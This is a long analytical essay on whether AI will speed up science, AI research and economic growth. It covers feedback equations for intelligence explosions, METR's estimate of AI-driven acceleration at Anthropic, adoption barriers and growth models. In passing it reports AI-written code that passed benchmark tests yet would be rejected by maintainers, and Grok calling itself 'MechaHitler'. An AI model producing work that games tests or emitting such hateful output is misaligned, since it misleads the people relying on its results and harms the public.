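CRISPR shows how much the shares can differ. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, and scientists turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Experiments on bacteria are quick. Even 200 in a row, at a week each, would take less than four years, so the 25-year path to gene editing could have been more than six times as fast. Regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine 11 years later, in 2023. If those 11 years had stayed the same, the whole path would have taken about 15 years instead of 36, making it only 2.4 times as fast. Amodei's forecast is therefore more plausible for discoveries than for treatments.

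He has an answer for treatments as well. He argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that better drugs would need smaller trials. The statistics support him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs roughly

16 × (s/d)²

patients in each of two groups, where d is the average effect and s is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. If s is 200 millilitres of lung capacity, a drug that preserves 50 millilitres needs 512 patients in all, while one that preserves 200 needs only 32. At the recruitment rate projected for rentosertib's Phase 3, that is 30 months of enrolment compared with two.

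A small trial cannot rule out rare harms. To be 95 percent confident that a side effect strikes fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers must observe about 3,000 patients without a case. If an effect takes a year to appear, even a very small trial takes at least a year. Trials can be both large and quick when the effect is strong and the illness is common. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 40,000 volunteers in a COVID-19 vaccine trial and had a clear result in less than four months. Few other diseases infect people as often or attract as much money.

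It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast, because its five to ten years start only when AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He thought this could happen as early as 2026, so even five years would end in 2031 at the earliest. Progress in the two years since the essay has been uneven. Claude can now design protein binders in days instead of weeks or months, which is close to the acceleration he predicted, but only for one early step. Over the same period, rentosertib went from the end of one trial to the start of the next.

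Anthropic's new enzyme system could provide an early test. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which links to Amodei's essay, explains that the company formed its biology group in the spring of 2026 to find out whether AI can speed up discoveries like CRISPR. Scientists took 20 years after first noticing the CRISPR repeats to prove by experiment, in 2007, that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses. At ten times that pace, they would learn what the new system does by about 2028. Part of any speedup would be due to what biologists already know from CRISPR about what such repeats can mean.

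## Whether AI research is itself limited by experiments

AI experiments run on computers, so researchers do not have to wait for cells to divide or patients to recover, and small experiments are quick. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a full run now takes less than two minutes. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. Those runs use so many chips that a laboratory can run very few of them. Computing power may therefore be the scarce input in AI research, and an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much progress good researchers can make without more of it.

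### The feedback equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) starts from a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate. In that model the proportional growth rate of A is

δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. With λ at 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.3, each doubling of A makes the same researchers' progress 19 percent slower.

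If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, then L equals C × A, and the growth rate becomes

δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each doubling of A then adds research effort faster than it uses up the easy ideas. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
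| 0.3 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | accelerates |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | steady exponential growth |
| 1.3 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | slows down |

With β at 0.3, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. People who use such equations think the equations could describe part of an explosion, well before some limit takes over. He also points out that A measures the number of researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are, so the equation describes an explosion of labour. A laboratory could use some of that labour to make the AI more intelligent, which might make progress faster than the equation implies.

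### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer will always be proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. His evidence was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person was enough for him to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. An intelligence explosion would require gains in intelligence to keep producing large gains in design ability while machine intelligence grew by many orders of magnitude.

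Returns to research have fallen sharply in other fields. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and companies kept up the pace only by hugely increasing the labour and capital they put into that research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because any sensible researcher finds the easy ideas first.

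He is probably right, but the feedback equation already accounts for this through β, and in his own example β is low enough for progress to accelerate. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while the effort behind each new doubling rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, so β is about a fifth of λ. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, progress would have sped up. AI software may be less favourable than chips. Some of the effort in chip research also consisted of factories and equipment, which more efficient software would not double.

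Thorstad's warning about extrapolation is harder to answer. In 1960 researchers fitted the same type of explosive growth curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations now projects that population will level off at around 11 billion.

He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Ord shows that whether gains look linear can depend on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player has odds of about 10 to 1 against someone rated 400 points lower, and 100 to 1 against someone rated 800 points lower, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Ord's point doesn't apply to weather forecasts, because an extra day of useful forecast is a natural unit, and each extra day has needed a large multiple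 of the computing power.

### How an explosion could level off

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next. Ord calls this time the "generation time", and most of his paper is about its effects.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. They take two years to double the chips' speed, then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. They reach infinite speed after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. If that time has any minimum, however short, even enormous improvements in each generation can't produce infinite growth in a finite time.

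He thinks a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would soon run out of improvements. Improving pretraining (the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text) takes months. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

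Ord therefore expects an explosion to pass through phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. The laws of physics could set that ceiling, but silicon chips, neural networks or a lack of training data might impose a much lower one, so an explosion could end well short of the best possible mind.

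A minimum time per generation would rule out infinite growth, but not a fast takeoff. If Solomonoff's researchers needed at least a month for each generation, they would still eventually double their speed every month, which is a 4,096-fold increase in a year. If a generation took at least three months and brought only a 10 percent improvement, the increase would be 46 percent a year. The difference comes mainly from how much each generation adds.

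### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The equation so far leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu put it in with the constant-elasticity formula, and then ask when software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ is greater than β, where γ is the weight on computing power |
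| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

When the elasticity is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. An explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

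To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes its staff, wages, chip rental price and estimated research computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so the estimate depends on how strongly companies responded. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much computing per researcher when the relative price of computing halves. On this estimate, researchers can easily replace computing power, and an explosion is possible.

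In their second calculation, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing power. They divided each company's research computing by the amount it used for training, because an experiment at or near the scale of the largest models needs more computing as those models grow. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

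The two answers differ because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. In the actual data, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If they wanted computing itself, they bought more of something that had become cheap, as buyers do when it can replace something else. If they wanted large experiments, they spent more on something that had become expensive, as buyers do when they cannot manage without it.

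The data cannot show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of large experiments every year, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices another way. An elasticity of 0.89 is just below the threshold of 1, but with equal weights it would still let unlimited thinking raise research effort around 300-fold.

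An AI researcher might contribute most by learning more from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale carried over reliably, a laboratory could run a thousand experiments with the resources needed for one at full scale. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to learn from small experiments stays constant. Even if their second calculation is correct, experiments would limit research less if AI substantially improved that ability.

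More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These researchers evidently think AI labour is currently worth a lot of computing power. But we can't infer from this what would happen with a thousand times as much AI labour, since people will trade a little of one input for another even when the elasticity is well below 1.

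Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their code output. An eightfold rise suggests either that the other work is not such a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code is less valuable.

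### The Goodhart singularity

Even if AI research sped up enormously, the result might be a machine that excels mainly at AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data to let them practise most things. People have written plenty about how to negotiate with a militia or run a large company, but there are almost no step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Reed compares training on such writing to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.

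Coding is different because programs are text, and the internet contains a vast number of them. Reed thinks more efficient learning would not help much in other fields, because a machine cannot learn from data that do not exist. He does not expect simulation to supply the missing data either, since whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers choose to buy, and nobody can simulate preferences that customers have yet to reveal.

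An isolated laboratory would have to rely on its own tests. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. AI systems that used a test of business skill to improve their successors might produce models that score ever higher but still run businesses badly. There is some evidence of this problem even in coding. According to *Notes* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark.

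The best reply starts from an exception that Reed makes himself. AI companies are their own customers for coding, so they can tell whether a model really helps their researchers. They can also measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is harder to game than a test of particular skills. These signals may be enough to keep the feedback loop running. The loop could then produce an AI that learns a new job from a few weeks of experience, as a capable person does, so companies would not need years of data from every industry.

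Reed anticipates this and asks how the laboratory could perfect such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But the laboratory could test its learning on games, unfamiliar software and branches of mathematics left out of the training data. Success there would not guarantee success with customers or militias, though the tests would cover more than a single benchmark. Reed's argument gives a good reason to expect that the machine would need real experience before it could outperform people at everything. How long that would take depends on how fast it learned, which his argument doesn't establish.

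### The pace of progress in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining. The measure is loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each word or piece of a word that came next. Lower is better. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. The typical value of p rose from 37 percent for the first of these models to 47 percent for the last.

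Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, so it does not follow that AI made its research seven times as fast. The ratio is also large because the earlier rate was so low. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. That would produce the same bend in the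 line without any feedback loop.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. So progress before 2026 was faster than the loss record suggests.

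The size of a fall in loss is also hard to interpret, because some of the text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. Their main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the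 change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, the kind of measure Reed distrusts. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

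METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and is not confident in the conclusion.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company as a whole would be only twice as fast if the speedup applied to 55 percent of its work and the rest took as long as before.

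In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's report led many people to expect faster progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation would put fully automated AI research less than a year away. Forecasts that people shortened because of METR's estimate should not count as further evidence of acceleration. The extrapolation assumes that the speedup will keep growing. Ord warns against inferring an explosion from growth rates that rise over a limited period, because the same rise could be the start of a curve that soon levels off.

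### What AI agents can do on their own

People still direct most AI research. According to Infobae, METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon contribute more.

Agents working alone made only small gains when METR tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reduce a model's training time. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent reduction cost about $2,500 in human labour, so $10,000 would buy about 4 percent. That estimate is very uncertain, partly because most of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, with up to $10,000 each, while two older models made no real progress. The person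 who maintains the contest thought about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

This result is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. The speedrun test measures what an agent can discover alone, while the estimate is about how fast a company improves its models when people direct the research and use agents as assistants. The Indian Express also attributes the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models, so a test of public models may understate what the agents used by Anthropic's staff could do.

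OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of the time at launching them. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts of a fast takeoff implied.

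The feedback equation assumes that AI can do all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could become at most ten times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to do that tenth too. That work may include coming up with original ideas, which was a weakness of the agents in the speedrun test. OpenAI reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

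## How fast discoveries are put to use

An AI company can use its own model as soon as it works, because its engineers know the system and need no outside approval. A hospital has to find a suitable product, train its staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and sometimes wait for a change in the law. Narayanan and Kapoor think such steps will make the effects of AI emerge over decades, however quickly laboratories improve their models.

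### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to ordinary use into four stages, each with its own limits on speed:

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | A method that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell |
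| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The ability to pass the bar exam does not make an AI system a useful legal product, since lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Unreliability also makes it hard to turn a capability into a product. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. To complete 99 percent of such tasks without a mistake, it would have to get 99.99 percent of the steps right.

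Concerns about safety slow early adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex systems are harder to test for every situation they might meet. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

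Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. This is a large part of his disagreement with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that a laboratory in the scenario builds superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect progress to come from research and use informing each other over a long period.

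A more capable AI would relax some of these limits, because it would make fewer mistakes and its users would need less training. It would have less effect on licensing laws and union contracts, because those change only when people agree to change them.

### Factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises the economic historian Paul David's account. In 1899, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Factories took about forty years to get halfway to full electrification. Productivity growth then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and the increase was correlated with the installation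 of more motors.

Part of the delay came from the layout of steam-powered factories. One large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shafts. But this often required a new building, and an owner with a working factory had little reason to put one up.

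The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity by much.

These cases show that a discovery can have a large effect even after a long delay, but not that it always will. Krugman thinks economists should give just as much weight to the productivity boom from information technology, which ended disappointingly early, and to the boom after the Second World War, which did not come from any radical new technology.

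AI also differs from electricity in that a company with an internet connection can try a new model within minutes, without buying motors or putting up a building. And AI can help managers redesign work around it, which an electric motor could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that managers usually know roughly what to change but have trouble getting everyone to go along. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is logically correct, because fast and slow technologies can both start slowly.

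### Self-driving cars

In 2005 a driverless car from Stanford won a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Jones uses the twenty years since then as an example of how slowly a transformation can arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to explain why. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, went through a similar loop in hours by playing against itself. The loop took two decades for cars because no company could safely put thousands of vehicles on the road until a few had done well.

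By late 2026 driverless cars worked, within limits. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But half a million rides a week is only about one ride a year for every 13 Americans, so after twenty years of development most people still hardly ever ride in a driverless car.

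On November 11 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops reported two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of them still without a fix. A human driver who made the same mistake would have lost one licence, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a fault in a few can stop the whole fleet. A correction can also reach every car at once.

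AI Futures Project asks why AI took so long to learn to drive when teenagers learn in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It answers that current AI learns inefficiently from data, and it sees no reason why future systems should. A teenager, however, has had sixteen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson. Faster learning would have helped, but a company also has to show that its cars are safe, which takes a lot of driving however quickly the software learned. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so at that rate 270 million miles would result in three or four deaths. That is enough driving to compare injuries, but too little to compare deaths with much confidence.

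### Whether AI can bypass institutions

AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its computers and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants advice from a chatbot only has to type a question. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It also points out that some companies do not wait for safety checks. In July 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly, and millions of people continued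 to ask it factual questions.

Its forecast also depends on adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Hospitals and car factories could lag for decades in adopting AI without affecting the part of the scenario in which AI companies use AI to improve AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". Hundreds of millions of people may be able to use a new capability at once, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

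The two figures for doctors, 76 percent and 12 percent, come from different surveys with different questions, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that many doctors had tried a chatbot on a clinical question but far fewer had made it part of diagnosis. The figure for reasoning models is weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view than it looks, because they also report that use of those models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to reason at length. That product change removed a barrier within days that users had not overcome in a year.

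Other barriers are harder to remove. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect artificial general intelligence to "dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions" and leave only progress. Their scepticism is reasonable because many institutions exist to settle conflicts between people who want different things, and better reasoning does not make those conflicts disappear. Even if an AI designed the best possible flight path for a new runway, the people living under it would still object to the noise. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not replacing it.

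AI Futures Project also expects a superintelligence to help by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is possible, since people do change institutions by persuasion, but it assumes that officials who benefit from a rule will give it up when they hear a good argument.

Bold adopters probably set the pace only where they can take business from cautious ones. A software company that refuses to use AI may lose its customers to one that does. But no rival can open a second air traffic control system, and Waymo could not keep driving on California's freeways without the regulator's permission, however much risk it was willing to take. Strong competition can also use up the gains from adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in law and scientific research, higher productivity often feeds an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many pages, the court has more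 to read and no more disputes get settled.

Organisations also rely on know-how that nobody has written down. An experienced machine operator may hear that a bearing is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. An AI trained on manuals would lack this knowledge, which is one reason to expect slow adoption. Noah Smith, who thinks AI can exploit regularities too complex for people to explain, has suggested that it may also capture unwritten know-how. A system that recorded the machines' sounds and which machines failed could learn to recognise the warning sound without a description. Every factory could then use that system, whereas a human apprentice would need years to learn the same skill. But factories would first have to install microphones, and workers may resist being recorded by a system that could replace them.

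### Weak links in the economy

Even a technology that everyone has adopted may raise total output only slightly if it improves just a few tasks. For example, software makes up about 2 percent of American output, and Jones calculates that an infinite amount of it would make the country about 2 percent richer.

The calculation uses the constant-elasticity production function, with tasks as the inputs. Let s be the share of spending that goes to the tasks that become infinitely productive, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which has to be below 1. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

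(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s at 2 percent and σ at 0.5, the factor is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to half of all the work that people are paid for, as a rough stand-in for cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of national income, so s is then one third. The table adds the case in which machines do all human work infinitely well:

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Gain, σ = 0.3 | Gain, σ = 0.5 | Gain, σ = 0.75 |
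|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of human work (one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| All human work (two thirds) | 60% | 200% | 2,600% |

Jones and Tonetti favour an elasticity of 0.3. To make the result seem less odd, Jones points out that a person today has access to about 100 million times as many transistors as someone in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive.

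The 2 percent figure applies only to what software does now. If programs cost nothing, people would use them for work that they now do by hand or leave undone, and s would rise. So the calculation is a good answer to the claim that automating programming would by itself transform the economy, but it is of little use for judging the effects of an AI that can do most jobs. Even the gain in the last row of the table happens only once, and it leaves out new inventions, which sustain growth in most economic models.

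To include inventions, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, and machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from giving tasks to machines that kept improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from adding workers or equipment.

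This history depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half the estimated pace, the guaranteed gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures with a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation. In the first, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business as a whole. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under steady growth. In the second, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need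 people. Slides from a May 2026 talk by Jones show slightly faster growth in both cases, with growth reaching 13 percent by 2040 in the second.

The second simulation shows how weak links affect timing. Even with all machines improving as fast as computers, the explosion takes about forty years, because output depends on the shrinking set of tasks that people still do. The simulation's dates are not a forecast, since it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, well above what the American economy achieved.

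The slow simulation does not imply that growth stays low forever. When some tasks always need people but their share shrinks towards zero, growth eventually settles at

Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and output. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, the value for private business, long-run growth is 19 percent a year. It would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 99 percent if Φ were 0.99, and above 1 growth explodes. Small errors in measuring the past therefore make an enormous difference to the distant future. They matter much less over the next few decades, because the economy approaches its long-run rate so slowly.

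Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical work and "intelligence" work, which people can do remotely. Intelligence work is a large category, since about 60 percent of workers could do their jobs from home at the height of the pandemic. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought, because someone has to be there. Kording and Marinescu argue that the two kinds of work are complements. A better recipe improves a meal only up to a point, and somebody still has to cook it. Excellent teaching materials did not prevent pupils from falling behind when schools closed. If this is right, the returns to intelligence level off, no matter how fast AI improves.

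In the baseline simulation, wages rise at first as AI makes intelligence work more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. When the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and level off some time after AI takes over the last intelligence task. If AI can easily replace physical products and services, as a video call replaces a visit, output can grow without limit.

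The levelling off follows from assuming that the two kinds of work are complements and that the amount of physical work stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu took the elasticity between them from research on workers and machines in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to how far planning can replace construction. Their model is useful because it lets an economist and an AI researcher identify the number they disagree about.

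### Objections to the growth models

Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of the past but doubts that it applies to AI. In their model, each new idea improves machines at every task, according to a fixed pattern. Real inventors work on what pays most, which is usually the bottleneck. In the earlier example of a hundred units of thinking and one of physical work, with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the physical work would add almost 200 times as much output as doubling the thinking, so a company would pay far more for it. But people have had this incentive for a long time, and nursing and construction have remained weak links partly because they are hard to improve. AI has to make them easier to improve before the incentive can have much effect.

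Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number could grow as fast as companies invest in chips. Slow growth in human labour is the main drag on growth in the model. AI might also improve people's work on the bottleneck tasks, for example by helping an electrician find a fault. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, so it captures such cooperation poorly. AI may also make ideas easier to find, in which case the relationship between research and new ideas over the past forty years would be a bad guide to the next forty. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

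The blog Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by pointing out that a task such as tilling the soil can stay the same while the method changes from a hand tool to an ox and then to a satellite-guided tractor. But a business can also reorganise production so that it no longer needs a task. Electrified factories no longer needed anyone to look after overhead shafts, and an online shop needs nobody at the till. In the equations, dropping a task has the same effect as automating it perfectly. The objection is therefore consistent with the logic of weak links, but it gives a reason to think they may disappear faster than the historical record suggests.

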